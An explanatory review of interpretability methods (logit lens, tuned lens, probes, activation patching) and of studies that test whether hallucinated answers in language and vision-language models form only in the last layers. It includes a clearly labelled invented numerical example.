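# Hallucinated and true content across the layers of transformer language models

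## How layers build an answer, and how researchers read them

One hypothesis about why language models make things up is that facts form in the earlier layers, while fabricated content appears only in the last few. On this view, the earlier layers hold nothing stable when the model fabricates an answer.

A language model is a program that continues a text by computing how likely each possible next piece of text is. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, with each layer revising the output of the one below. A hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported. In the experiments that bear on the hypothesis, it is usually a wrong answer to a factual question. According to rival accounts, the right answer may be present halfway up the stack before later layers displace it, or wrong answers may form early, by the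 same process as right ones. True facts might also appear late, in which case a late appearance would not distinguish hallucinated content from true content.

Content can be "late" in two senses that are easy to confuse. The model runs once for every token (a word or a fragment of a word) and appends each new token to the text before it runs again, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *PatchLens*, a paper on a browser tool for inspecting models. Content is late in depth if it appears only in the last layers while the model computes one token, and late in the completion if it belongs to a later token of the reply.

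Tokens that come later in an answer can settle in earlier layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, followed correct answers such as "New York City" through Pythia-6.9B, a research model with 32 layers. In three-token answers, the first token emerged around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12, presumably because "New York" leaves little doubt about "City". The hypothesis is about layers, so evidence that a model goes wrong in its fifth sentence rather than its first leaves it open.

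### What a layer adds

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a model first splits the text into tokens. Models split text differently, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum". The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The largest version of GPT-2, an older model used in much of this research, has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

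Each layer then makes two additions to the vector at each position in the text:

x_l = x_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

Here x_l is the vector after layer l, a_l is the output of that layer's attention, and m_l is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP). The formula omits some normalization steps. Only attention moves information between positions. It forms a weighted mix of information from the current position and earlier ones. The MLP works on one position at a time, and several research groups describe it as a kind of memory that adds particular stored content when the incoming vector contains particular patterns.

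The residual stream is the running vector at a position. Layers only add to it, so whatever one layer contributes stays in the stream until a later layer adds something that cancels it. It therefore makes sense to ask whether content from layer 15 is still present at layer 48.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U. The result is one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model makes a prediction like this at every position, but the next token of the reply depends on the prediction at the last position.

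### How a model recalls a fact

The standard account of factual recall comes from two papers, both based on experiments that disrupted a model's computation and observed how its answer changed.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran the largest GPT-2 on 1,000 factual statements, each under three conditions. In the clean run, the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" should yield "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the probability of the right answer fell by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third run, they kept the noise but restored the clean value of one vector, at one layer and one position. If the right answer becomes likely again, that vector carried information the answer depends on.

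Vectors at the last position in the last layers had a strong effect, as expected, because the output is computed directly from them. Vectors at the subject's last token in the middle layers also had a strong effect, which was less expected. Restoring the single vector at that token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed. Most of this came through the MLPs, whose effect at that token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject and that attention in later layers copies them to the last position.

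Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, cut connections instead of restoring vectors. For GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, they took about 1,200 prompts each that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". They then blocked attention between chosen positions over a window of layers, or zeroed the output of chosen components. They concluded that the models recall a fact in three steps.

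The early layers gradually add associations with the subject to the vector at its last token. For "Iron Man", the top tokens decoded from this vector included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Zeroing the early MLPs at that position cut this share by about 88%, while zeroing attention cut it by less than 30%.

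Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last position. Blocking this flow lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%.

Finally, at somewhat higher layers, attention at the last position extracts the wanted attribute from the enriched subject vector. Blocking the last position from attending to the subject at these layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. In the subject vector, the eventual answer ranked about 1,000th on average among roughly 50,000 tokens, and the attention output raised it to first, so attention does more than copy the top-ranked token.

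This pattern is not universal. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the attention output of at least one layer had the final answer as its own top token. Nearly a third of the prompts had no such layer, even among correct answers from a model that the researchers had picked for study. The papers also differ on where facts are stored. Meng and colleagues point to MLPs in the middle layers, while Geva and colleagues point to earlier MLPs and the parameters of attention itself. The roles of MLPs and attention also vary by model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models but found factual associations concentrated more in attention in models built on the Qwen architecture. The order of the steps is probably safer to rely on than the exact layers or components.

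This complicates the hypothesis, because even a correct answer reaches the last position only in the middle-to-upper layers. An experimenter who reads only that position will see true facts arrive fairly late, although related material appears much earlier at the subject token. The choice of position therefore matters as much as the choice of layer. Geva and colleagues also kept only prompts that the models answered correctly, so their three steps describe how models reach correct answers. Separate evidence is needed to show what happens at each step when the answer is wrong.

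### The logit lens

To say that an answer is present at layer 20, researchers need a way to turn that layer's vector into words. The simplest method goes back to *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist. The model already has a procedure for converting its final vector into token scores, and the post applies the same procedure to vectors from earlier layers.

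LogitLens(x_l) = W_U · Norm(x_l)

Norm is the model's final normalization. By the update formula, the final vector equals x_l plus everything the remaining layers add. The logit lens sets those additions to zero, so it gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer l.

The logit lens mostly works on GPT-2, although a network could rotate its vectors at every layer, lose no information, and still produce gibberish through the lens. Nostalgebraist suggested that it works because each layer adds to what is already in the stream, so the layers tend to share one coordinate system, and because the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, then better candidates, and often something close to the final distribution well before the last layer.

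The post also gives an example of what the lens misses. When a text uses "plasma" in a phrase and then repeats the phrase up to that word, GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" again, but the lens shows the word at the last position only in the very last layers. To copy the word, the model must have carried it in some form from its first occurrence. The word was therefore present in the computation long before it was readable (recoverable from a layer by a stated tool) at the position of the prediction.

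The logit lens has worse problems outside GPT-2. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) tested it on several model families and found two faults that matter for any claim about layers.

One is a systematic bias towards some tokens. They averaged the lens's distribution over many texts and compared the result with the model's average output. An unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability as the model does, even if it were wrong on individual texts. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. With a bias that large, a token can rank first at layer 20 because the lens gives it too much probability there in every text.

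The other fault is that the lens may simply return the input token. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, this was often the top token in more than half of the layers. After "The capital of France is", for example, such a reading would be "is". This differs from the blog post's finding that GPT-2's intermediate layers almost never resembled the input, so a lens reading can reflect different things in different models.

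Both faults can produce false evidence for the hypothesis. On a sample text in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable prediction before layer 21. Hallucinated answers in that model would therefore seem to appear late, but so would correct ones. A study that tests only hallucinated answers cannot use this result to support the hypothesis.

### The tuned lens, and the opposite risk

Belrose and colleagues proposed a repair. Before applying the logit lens, they pass the vector through a small correction, learned separately for each layer:

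TunedLens_l(x_l) = LogitLens(A_l · x_l + b_l)

The constant vector b_l approximates the average of what the remaining layers would add, where the logit lens uses zero. The matrix A_l converts from the coordinates of layer l to those of the final layer. Training adjusts only A_l and b_l, leaving the model frozen, to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final output. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In the paper's tests, the tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth.

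But because the lens is trained to match the model's output, it may predict the answer from correlated information before the model has computed it. Suppose attention has copied "France" and "capital" to the last position by layer 8, and the model retrieves "Paris" at layer 22. In the training texts, vectors that encode both words tend to occur with outputs that favour "Paris". The correction at layer 8 can learn that correlation, and the lens will then output "Paris" fourteen layers too early.

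In reply, Belrose and colleagues stress that the lens trains on the model's own output, not on true answers, so training does not push it to learn more than the model has learned. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) makes the same point. The paper gave language models sequences from an artificial random process whose ideal predictions can be calculated exactly. The tuned lens at early-to-middle layers came closer to those ideal predictions than the model's final output did, which would not happen if the lens simply reproduced that output.

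The reply rules out the tuned lens bringing in facts from outside the model, but the lens can still make a fact appear at too early a layer. This matters because the hypothesis is about when facts appear. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of models. They write that the learned corrections may hide intermediate steps, and cite work by Gurnee and colleagues from the same year in which the tuned lens skipped intermediate computation more than the logit lens did.

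A lens reading is more credible if interventions at the layers it picks out have a strong effect on the model. The evidence that they do is mixed. Belrose and colleagues identified the directions in the residual stream that most influence the tuned lens, then erased them in the running model. In one layer of Pythia-410M, the directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested how well the lenses identify the best layer for steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to push the output in a chosen direction. It compared their results with an exhaustive search over the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. The plain logit lens picked the best layer or one close to it for four of five families of tasks, while the tuned lens did so only for geography. On analogies, the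 tuned lens was three layers off, and steering at the layer it picked achieved 8% of the best possible effect.

The same paper also has a result in the other direction. At layer 27 of a Qwen model, the logit lens scored 0.002 on geography, while the tuned lens scored 0.576. So neither lens is a safe default. The logit lens tends to miss content that is already there, while the tuned lens tends to show it too early. An answer that emerges late under both is therefore a much better candidate for content that forms in late layers than one that emerges late under the logit lens alone.

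Gurnee and colleagues have since proposed a third instrument, the Jacobian lens. It replaces the learned correction with a measurement, averaged over many prompts, of how much a small change in the vector at layer l changes the final vector at the same and later positions. Barez and colleagues describe its aim as finding out what a vector is disposed to bring about rather than which token comes next. The lens works best over a band of layers, roughly 38% to 92% of the depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Below that band the readings are noisy, and above it they merely reproduce the output, so the lens is of limited use for the last layers, the ones the hypothesis singles out. Like the other lenses, it handles one token at a time, so a name that takes several tokens may show up only as an ambiguous fragment.

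### Probes

All the lenses express a layer in the model's vocabulary. But "this answer is probably wrong" is not a token, and to look for information of that kind researchers train probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes the vector at some layer and predicts a label, such as correct or incorrect:

ŷ = softmax(W · x_l + b)

Researchers fit the weights W and b to labelled examples and test the probe on separate examples. The usual score for hallucination detectors is the AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random hallucination above a random correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

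A high probe score shows that the label can be decoded from the layer. Barez and colleagues caution that the probe may be relying on something that only correlates with the label, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. They also note that later layers may never use the information, which could be left over from earlier processing. A low score doesn't prove that the information is absent, because a more flexible probe might have found it.

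More flexible probes are harder to interpret, because a flexible enough classifier can find patterns in almost anything. Researchers usually check for this with a control task. They train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels, and the difference is called selectivity. A probe with 80% accuracy on the real labels and 75% on the random ones would have a selectivity of five points, so its 80% would be weak evidence about the model. Barez and colleagues also recommend using linear probes wherever they are sufficient, and looking at the trend across layers as well as the single best layer. The trend matters here because studies that search over layers nearly always report the result from the best one.

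Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses the information that a probe detects. Researchers remove the probe's direction from the vector and let the model continue its computation. If the output gets worse, the model was using the removed information or something entangled with it. If the output doesn't change, the model may still have relied on a second copy of the information.

### Patching

Patching tests directly whether a vector causes an output. The restoration run of Meng and colleagues is an early version. The more common setup today uses two ordinary prompts. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the source prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and leads to "Paris", while the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of", leads to "Rome". The experimenter runs both, then runs the target again with one vector replaced by the vector from the same layer of the source run. When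 Lincroft and colleagues used the layer-20 vector at "Tower" as the replacement, the model completed the target prompt with "Paris".

However, the logit lens had earlier ranked "France" first for that vector and "Paris" only third. The vector was enough to produce "Paris" even though "Paris" was not its top token, so a search of the layers for top tokens alone would have missed it.

If patching in a vector changes the output, the vector is sufficient for the new answer in that context. The outcome depends on the chosen layer, position and pair of prompts, so researchers normally sweep over many. If the output doesn't change, Lincroft and colleagues conclude that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. That seems slightly too strong. Barez and colleagues point out that a redundant copy can preserve the behaviour in amnesic probing, and the same should hold for patching.

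Lenses and patching are most useful together. Using the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that when Pythia-6.9B answers a multiple-choice question, the permitted options (A, B, C, D) rise to the top ranks in the first half of the layers, and the model chooses among them later. To check this without the lens, they took vectors from a different task, in which the model labels a text "positive" or "negative", and patched them into multiple-choice questions. The model still answered with a letter when they patched early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched later ones. The switch came at about the depth the lens had indicated, so the lens had the timing right, at least for choices among fixed options, which are an easier test than open questions about facts.

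### Measuring stability: an invented example

The hypothesis is that fabricated content has nothing stable behind it, so testing it requires a measure of stability. The following example uses invented numbers and an invented model with 32 layers and a three-token vocabulary. The prompt is "The capital of France is".

| Token | Lens logit, layer 20 | Probability | Logit, final layer | Probability |
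|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Lyon | 1 | 0.24 | 3 | 0.84 |
| the | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.04 |

The probabilities come from softmax. At layer 20, the probability of "Paris" is e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67. Suppose also that "the" leads at every layer before 20, "Paris" leads from layer 20 to layer 27, and "Lyon" leads from layer 28 to the end. The model answers "Lyon", which is a hallucination.

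The **emergence layer** of a token is the first layer at which it enters the top k of the lens ranking, so it depends on the k that the experimenter chooses. With k = 1, "Paris" emerges at layer 20 and "Lyon" at layer 28, which appears to fit the hypothesis that true content emerges early and false content late. With k = 2, "Lyon" emerges by layer 20, where it already ranks second, so the wrong answer no longer seems to arise only in the last layers.

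**Persistence** is the share of layers, from the token's emergence to the final layer, at which the token is in the top k. With k = 1, "Paris" persists for 8 of 13 layers and "Lyon" for 5 of 5. A token that emerges late can more easily get a perfect score because few layers remain, so persistence means little without the emergence layer.

**Overwriting** occurs when a later layer demotes an answer that an earlier layer ranked highest, as happens to "Paris" at layer 28. The term applies whether the demoted answer is true or false. If the prompt had asked for the French city where the Rhône and the Saône meet, which is Lyon, the same numbers would mean that the model had corrected itself.

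To measure how far the whole prediction moved, many papers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each of two distributions, P and Q, with their average M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

KL(P ‖ M) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over tokens of P · ln(P / M). In the example, M is about 0.39, 0.54 and 0.07. The two KL terms are 0.19 and 0.21, and their average is about 0.20 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Identical distributions give 0, and the maximum is ln 2, about 0.69. The measure is symmetric, so a move from "Paris" to "Lyon" scores the same as the reverse. A large value shows that the late layers changed the prediction, but it does not show whether they improved it.

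Lens bias can make these readings wrong. If the lens in the example adds 1.5 to the logit of "Paris" at layer 20 in every text, the corrected logits are 0.5, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.31, 0.51 and 0.19. "Lyon" was already ahead at layer 20, so no overwriting took place.

The content of a stable representation should stay readable through the following layers, and changing it should change the output. Even a correct reading covers only the first requirement. Researchers can test the second by patching the layer-20 vector into a run about the capital of Italy. If that run now ends in "Paris", the vector carried a usable "Paris". If it ends in "Lyon", the lens poorly reflected the vector's effect on the output.

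Published measures are variations on these. Gupta and colleagues record both the earliest and the last layer at which the eventual output crosses a given rank, which distinguishes a token that rises once from one that rises and falls back. They also compute a decision flip rate, the share of top tokens at a layer that differ from the final one, which is very high in the early layers. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of top tokens come from the ten most frequent tokens in the language, such as "the", and about 80% of these are replaced by the final layer. The tuned lens does not appear to create this pattern, because the most frequent token still dominated the early layers after Gupta and colleagues cut the training updates for it by a factor of 1,000. Some overwriting therefore happens in almost every prediction, right or wrong, and is of interest only where the demoted token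 was a real candidate for the answer.

Belrose and colleagues use the prediction depth, the number of layers after which the top token stops changing, which is 28 in the invented example. They compared it with the point in training at which the model's top prediction for the same example became fixed, and found a positive correlation on every task they examined, from 0.16 to 0.66. Examples that a model learns late in training tend to settle at later layers. An answer may therefore settle late because the question is hard, whether or not the model is fabricating. Models also get hard questions wrong more often, so researchers who compare wrong answers with right ones will find that the wrong ones settle later unless they match the two sets for difficulty.

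## The view that fabricated answers surface only in the last layers

One way to match right and wrong answers for difficulty is to hold the fact constant. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* by asking a model for the same fact in several wordings and comparing the wordings that produced the right answer with those that didn't. Their paper has the clearest early evidence that fabricated answers surface only in the last layers, but several of its results suggest otherwise.

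The view has a plausible mechanism. If attention fails to extract the answer from the subject's vector, the model still has to produce a token, and the remaining layers can only supply one that fits the sentence. Because no earlier layer retrieved that token, a lens should detect it only near the output.

### One fact, two wordings

Jiang and colleagues built their prompts from COUNTERFACT, a dataset of facts that each link a subject to an object through a relation such as "capital" or "employer". They wrote several templates for each relation, usually three or four, which gave them more than 30,000 prompts. For capitals, the templates included "The capital city of {subject} is" and "What is {subject}'s capital city? It is". They ran the prompts through Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers, and always took the most probable next token. They counted a reply as correct if the answer appeared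 within the first ten tokens.

The comparison used facts that the model got right under one wording and wrong under another. The correct answer shows that the model has stored the fact in some form, so missing knowledge cannot explain the error.

Jiang and colleagues tracked tokens through the layers at the last position of the prompt. In the successful run, they tracked the first token of the correct answer. In the failed run, they tracked the first token of the wrong answer, along with the correct token to see whether it ever came close.

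Under the logit lens, correct answers became readable around layer 20 and stayed so until the output, while wrong answers became readable only in the last two layers. In most failed runs, the correct token never gained much probability. Jiang and colleagues concluded that a recalled fact passes an "information extraction point", after which the model keeps it in a form ready for output, and that wrong answers bypass this step.

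Two further experiments fit the view. The first measured how much each layer's attention and MLP pushed the last position towards a given token. In successful runs, both contributed about equally, most strongly around layer 20. In failed runs, layers around that depth still pushed somewhat towards the correct answer, but MLPs near the end suppressed it and promoted the wrong token. In more than 200 pairs of runs, the second experiment zeroed the output of attention or MLPs at individual positions. Early processing at the subject's position affected the output much less in failed runs than in successful ones, as would be expected if fabricated answers are not based on knowledge about the subject.

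### The tuned lens reverses the order

Under the tuned lens, correct answers again surfaced around layer 20, but wrong answers appeared earlier, often from the first layers on. The paper's main example is the mathematician Isaac Barrow. The model answered correctly after "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of". After "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it continued with "not clear from the provided biographical information". The logit lens showed this reply's first token, "not", almost only at the final layer, while the tuned lens showed it from the first layer onward. Jiang and colleagues write that wrong outputs tend to begin as guesses in the shallower layers. This is nearly the opposite of the view that their logit-lens curves support.

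They also looked at ranks, because a token can rank first even with a low probability if the rest is spread over a vocabulary of 32,000. For each relation, they considered the layers before the output and picked the one where the token ranked first most often under the logit lens. They then averaged the share of cases in which it ranked first at that layer over all relations. They did the same for the top five.

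| Token | Ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, in successful runs | 78% | 93% |
| Wrong reply, in failed runs | 68% | 93% |
| Correct answer, in failed runs | 31% | 57% |

The second row shows that wrong replies differ less from correct answers than the probability curves suggest. It does not show that wrong replies form early, because the best layer may be the last one before the output. Correct answers also often take first place late. Since 78% is the highest share at any layer before the output, at least 22% of correct answers must have taken first place only at the very end, compared with at least 32% of wrong replies. The third row also poses a problem for the view, because in nearly a third of failed runs the right answer reached the top and then lost its place.

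Jiang and colleagues suggest one possible explanation for why the lenses give different results on wrong replies. The model may encode its guess in a form that the logit lens cannot decode until the last layers. The tuned lens, which applies a correction at each layer, can decode it earlier.

The other explanation is word frequency. Gupta and colleagues compared the two lenses on Pythia-6.9B and found that the logit lens gives very frequent tokens far too little probability in the early layers. The tuned lens gives them, on average, about the same probability as the model's output does. A common word such as "not" should therefore appear early under the tuned lens and late under the logit lens, whether the reply is true or false. The tuned lens may produce "not" without information about Isaac Barrow, since the word often follows "It is" in ordinary text.

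Gupta and colleagues also grouped the model's predictions by part of speech. With the tuned lens, determiners such as "the" first reached rank 1 at around layer 5 in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. The correct answers in Jiang and colleagues' study also surfaced at layer 20, and they were mostly nouns naming cities, countries, languages and professions. The difference Jiang and colleagues found between right and wrong replies therefore looks a lot like a difference between content words and small common words.

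### Many of the errors were not fabrications

How far frequency can explain the result depends on what the wrong replies were. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 200 of them by hand and found that 109 named a wrong entity, 38 expressed uncertainty and 57 were irrelevant. Only a little over half of the sample were therefore wrong answers in the ordinary sense. When the model replies "Not clear from the provided biographical information", it fails to recall a known fact but does not make one up.

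The scoring increased the difference. Jiang and colleagues removed replies with negations from the correct set, which is sensible for judging answers, since "not mathematics" contains "mathematics", but leaves words like "not" almost entirely among the wrong answers. It also weakens the result from zeroing components, because a reply that says the information is missing would depend little on who the subject is, whether or not the same is true when a model invents a profession.

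The successful and failed runs also use different prompts, which could produce different curves by themselves. "Is in the field of" almost has to be followed by a noun, while "It is" can continue in dozens of ways. Holding the fact constant controls for its difficulty, but not for this difference in wording. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same template would have been a useful second test.

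The subject's obscurity does not seem to explain the mix of errors. Wrong entities accounted for about the same share of errors for subjects with fewer than 10,000 Wikipedia page views in the past year as for those with more than a million.

Gupta and colleagues ran a cleaner test of wrong facts, although for another purpose. They used Gemini 2.5 to discard continuations that stated no fact, such as "the best city in the world" after "The capital of USA is", and to mark where each wrong answer ended. The first token of a correct multi-token answer needed more layers than a correct single-token answer, but this difference disappeared among wrong answers in all four models. Gupta and colleagues suggest that recalling a wrong fact may take less effort. They used only the tuned lens, so the result cannot settle the disagreement between the lenses, but it gives no sign that wrong answers need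 extra layers once evasive replies are removed.

### What the 88% classifier learned

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the curves could identify hallucinations. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the probability of the reply's first token at each layer. The classifier can be used without the right answer. For Llama-2-7B-chat, it was 84% accurate with the logit-lens curve, 85% with the tuned-lens curve and 88% with both. With both curves, it was also 88% accurate for the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, about 87% for OPT-6.7B and 82% for Pythia-6.9B.

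So the curves carry information about correctness in several models, but the test is less convincing as evidence about fabrication. Jiang and colleagues shuffled all the curves and set aside 20% for testing. This random split puts the same relations and templates in both the training and test data, and often the same fact in different wordings. If the model fails more often after "It is", a classifier can do well by recognizing the curve typical of that template. Testing on templates and relations that were absent from training would rule this out.

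Accuracy also depends on how many examples belong to each class. If 80% of the replies in a dataset are correct, a classifier that always predicts "correct" is 80% accurate. The paper does not give the class balance alongside its accuracies. The AUROC would have been more informative because it does not depend on that balance.

The most important missing baseline is a classifier given only the model's final probability. According to Jiang and colleagues, wrong replies do not reach a notably high probability even at the final layer, so this classifier might do nearly as well as one given the whole curve. The intermediate layers would then add little. Without that baseline, the 88% can't be attributed to how a token's probability changes across the layers.

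### Evidence from image captions

More recent support for the view comes mostly from vision-language models, which receive an image as well as text. A hallucination in this setting is usually an object that the caption mentions but the image does not contain. The results apply only partly to factual questions, because the evidence for a true caption is in the input, while the evidence for a true answer about Isaac Barrow has to come from the model's parameters.

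Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, report that truthful words gather probability on their final candidates in earlier layers than hallucinated words do. They let three models write captions for images from AMBER, a benchmark that marks which objects are really there, and applied the logit lens at each truthful or hallucinated object word. Their measure is the top-K mass:

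M_K(l) = Σ p_l(w), summed over the tokens w in S_K

S_K is the set of the K most probable tokens at the final layer, and p_l(w) is the probability that the lens assigns to token w at layer l. The top-K mass at layer l is the sum of p_l(w) over the tokens in S_K. In all three models (InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT), truthful words had a higher top-K mass than hallucinated words between about layers 20 and 30. Fazli and colleagues call this a gap in "commitment depth" and report that it holds for values of K from 20 to 80.

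In the invented example where the model answers "Lyon" instead of "Paris", the set contains only "Lyon" when K = 1, and the mass at layer 20 is 0.24. When K = 2, the set also contains "Paris", and the mass is 0.91. The answer would then seem settled by layer 20, although later layers still determine which of the two words the model outputs. With K = 40, an early rise in the mass means that there are fewer likely candidates, but not that the final answer is already the most probable one.

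Uncertainty at the output also lowers the whole curve. Suppose the top 40 tokens have a final combined probability of 0.95 for a truthful word and 0.75 for a hallucinated one. If both reach 60% of their final value by layer 24, their top-K masses at that layer are 0.57 and 0.45. The curves differ even though neither prediction formed earlier than the other. Dividing each curve by its final value would remove this effect, but Fazli and colleagues compare the undivided values.

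One of the paper's examples suggests that uncertainty matters a good deal. In one caption, "There" had a very low average top-K mass, 0.11, at the start of a sentence that went on to describe something absent from the image. The word "There" is neither true nor false, and its low mass may reflect only the many ways the model could have continued at that point.

Fazli and colleagues also used the measure to reduce hallucinations. Their method takes the vector behind the first word of the caption, which carries information about the image, and mixes it back into layer 10 as the model generates later words. One version uses a fixed weight, and the other increases the weight when the average top-K mass is low. The fixed version cut the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with a hallucinated object from 55.2% to 35.2%, and the adaptive version cut it to 34.0%. For InstructBLIP the rates were 32.4% and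 32.2%, and for LLaVA-NeXT the adaptive version was slightly worse. On AMBER, the adaptive version's rate of hallucinated responses was one to two points lower than the fixed version's. Most of the benefit came from adding the image information, and little came from adjusting the weight according to top-K mass.

### Fluctuation between neighbouring layers

Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *SAKED*, measure how much the prediction changes from one layer to the next. They compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the logit-lens distributions of neighbouring layers and subtract it from 1, so a high score means a stable transition. In their main example, LLaVA-1.5 describes a picture of a bus and mentions "people" who are not there. The prediction is stable from layer 24 to layer 27, then the divergence jumps at around layer 28. Li and colleagues take such large fluctuations as a sign of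 a higher risk of hallucination.

A single caption is weak evidence for a general pattern. In this example, the leading candidates at the final layer also include both "passengers" and "people", and a shift of probability between these two would raise the divergence while barely changing the claim about the picture.

The idea also seems to conflict with the results on factual recall. Jiang and colleagues found that a steep rise in the middle-to-later layers, which is a large change between neighbouring layers, is typical of correct answers. The two findings are compatible only if the depth of the change matters, with a jump at layer 20 indicating successful recall and one at layer 28 indicating hallucination. A stability score that ignores depth would penalize both.

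Even a jump in the last few layers is not specific to errors. Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Revealing Perception and Generation Dynamics in LVLMs* that the leading token in vision-language models often changes in the final two layers, in both correct and hallucinated outputs. In one example "red" wrongly replaces "black" as the colour of an apple, and in another "brick" correctly replaces "side".

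SAKED uses the stability score, together with two scores based on attention, to choose which layers to favour when the model picks a word. Li and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to see what each contributed. Without the stability score for neighbouring layers, the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 35.7% to 38.6% on average over four models. Most of the increase came from InstructBLIP, where the share rose from 42.2% to 48.4%. For Qwen2.5-VL it rose only from 32.2% to 32.4%. The score seems useful for choosing layers in some models, but this does not show that fluctuation causes hallucinations or that hallucinated words first appear where the fluctuation is.

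### Is there really nothing in the middle layers?

Lyu and colleagues also provide perhaps the best support for the second half of the view, that a fabrication has no stable basis in the model. They applied the logit lens separately to the attention and MLP outputs in each layer. In their examples, a hallucinated token such as "red" never ranked first in either. It stayed among the weaker candidates over many layers and gradually gained enough support to overtake the correct token. On this account, no single component strongly promotes the false token. But the token was already a candidate well before the last layers, which contradicts the first half of the view.

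Other measurements find a difference between true and hallucinated content much earlier than the last layers. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) reports that in LLaVA-v1.5-7B a probe can detect by layer 12 whether an object word is a hallucination. In three vision-language models studied in *TruthLens* (2026), real and hallucinated objects became easier to separate mainly between 30% and 70% of the depth, with little change after that. Such a probe may be detecting missing support from the image, while the false word itself still forms later. In that case, the middle layers would still contain information that the support is missing.

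For text-only models, *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a signal from a band of middle MLP layers (12 to 18 in the Llama and Qwen models tested, and 20 to 26 in Mistral). The signal is high for names, numbers and other factual tokens and close to zero for function words. It spikes abnormally more often for hallucinated tokens than for other tokens. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the middle layers contribute nothing to a fabricated fact.

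### Common words, uncertain words and false words

Word frequency and uncertainty could each produce the curves that support the view, though not equally well in every study. Frequency is a strong candidate for explaining the results of Jiang and colleagues, because many of the wrong replies in their study named no entity. It explains less about the caption results, where both groups consisted of object words. Hallucinated objects may still be more common words on average, since models tend to add things that usually appear in such scenes, and it would be easy to match the two groups on frequency.

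Bu, Zou and colleagues start from a similar observation in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* (AAAI 2026), but interpret it as a matter of confidence. Using the logit lens, they saw that well-established names and phrases emerge and stabilize in earlier layers, while less certain words become clear only in deeper ones. They then built a measure to predict whether an answer is correct.

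The measure uses the cosine similarity between the vector at each layer and the final vector, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. For each token, Bu and colleagues find the layer τ at which the similarity curve bends most sharply. A stability score is high if the similarity varied little before τ, and a convergence score is the average rise per layer from τ to the final layer L. Because the similarity at the final layer is always 1, the convergence score reduces to a simple expression:

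(1 − s_τ) / (L − τ)

Here s_τ is the similarity at layer τ. In a model with 32 layers, a token that reaches a similarity of 0.8 by layer 12 scores 0.2 / 20, or 0.01. A token still at 0.2 by layer 28 scores 0.8 / 4, or 0.2. A late jump therefore counts as a sign of confidence under the convergence score, the opposite of what the opening observation would suggest.

The stability score is closer to that observation, but it performed poorly on its own. Over 24 combinations of model and dataset, its AUROC ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 and fell below 0.5 in ten. The convergence score alone ranged from 0.47 to 0.68. Together the two reached 0.62 to 0.84 and beat every rival method in the comparison. Much of that lead came from Bu and colleagues' decision to give more weight to answer tokens that received more attention. With a plain average, the combined score for the largest Llama model fell behind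 the best rival method on all four question-answering datasets.

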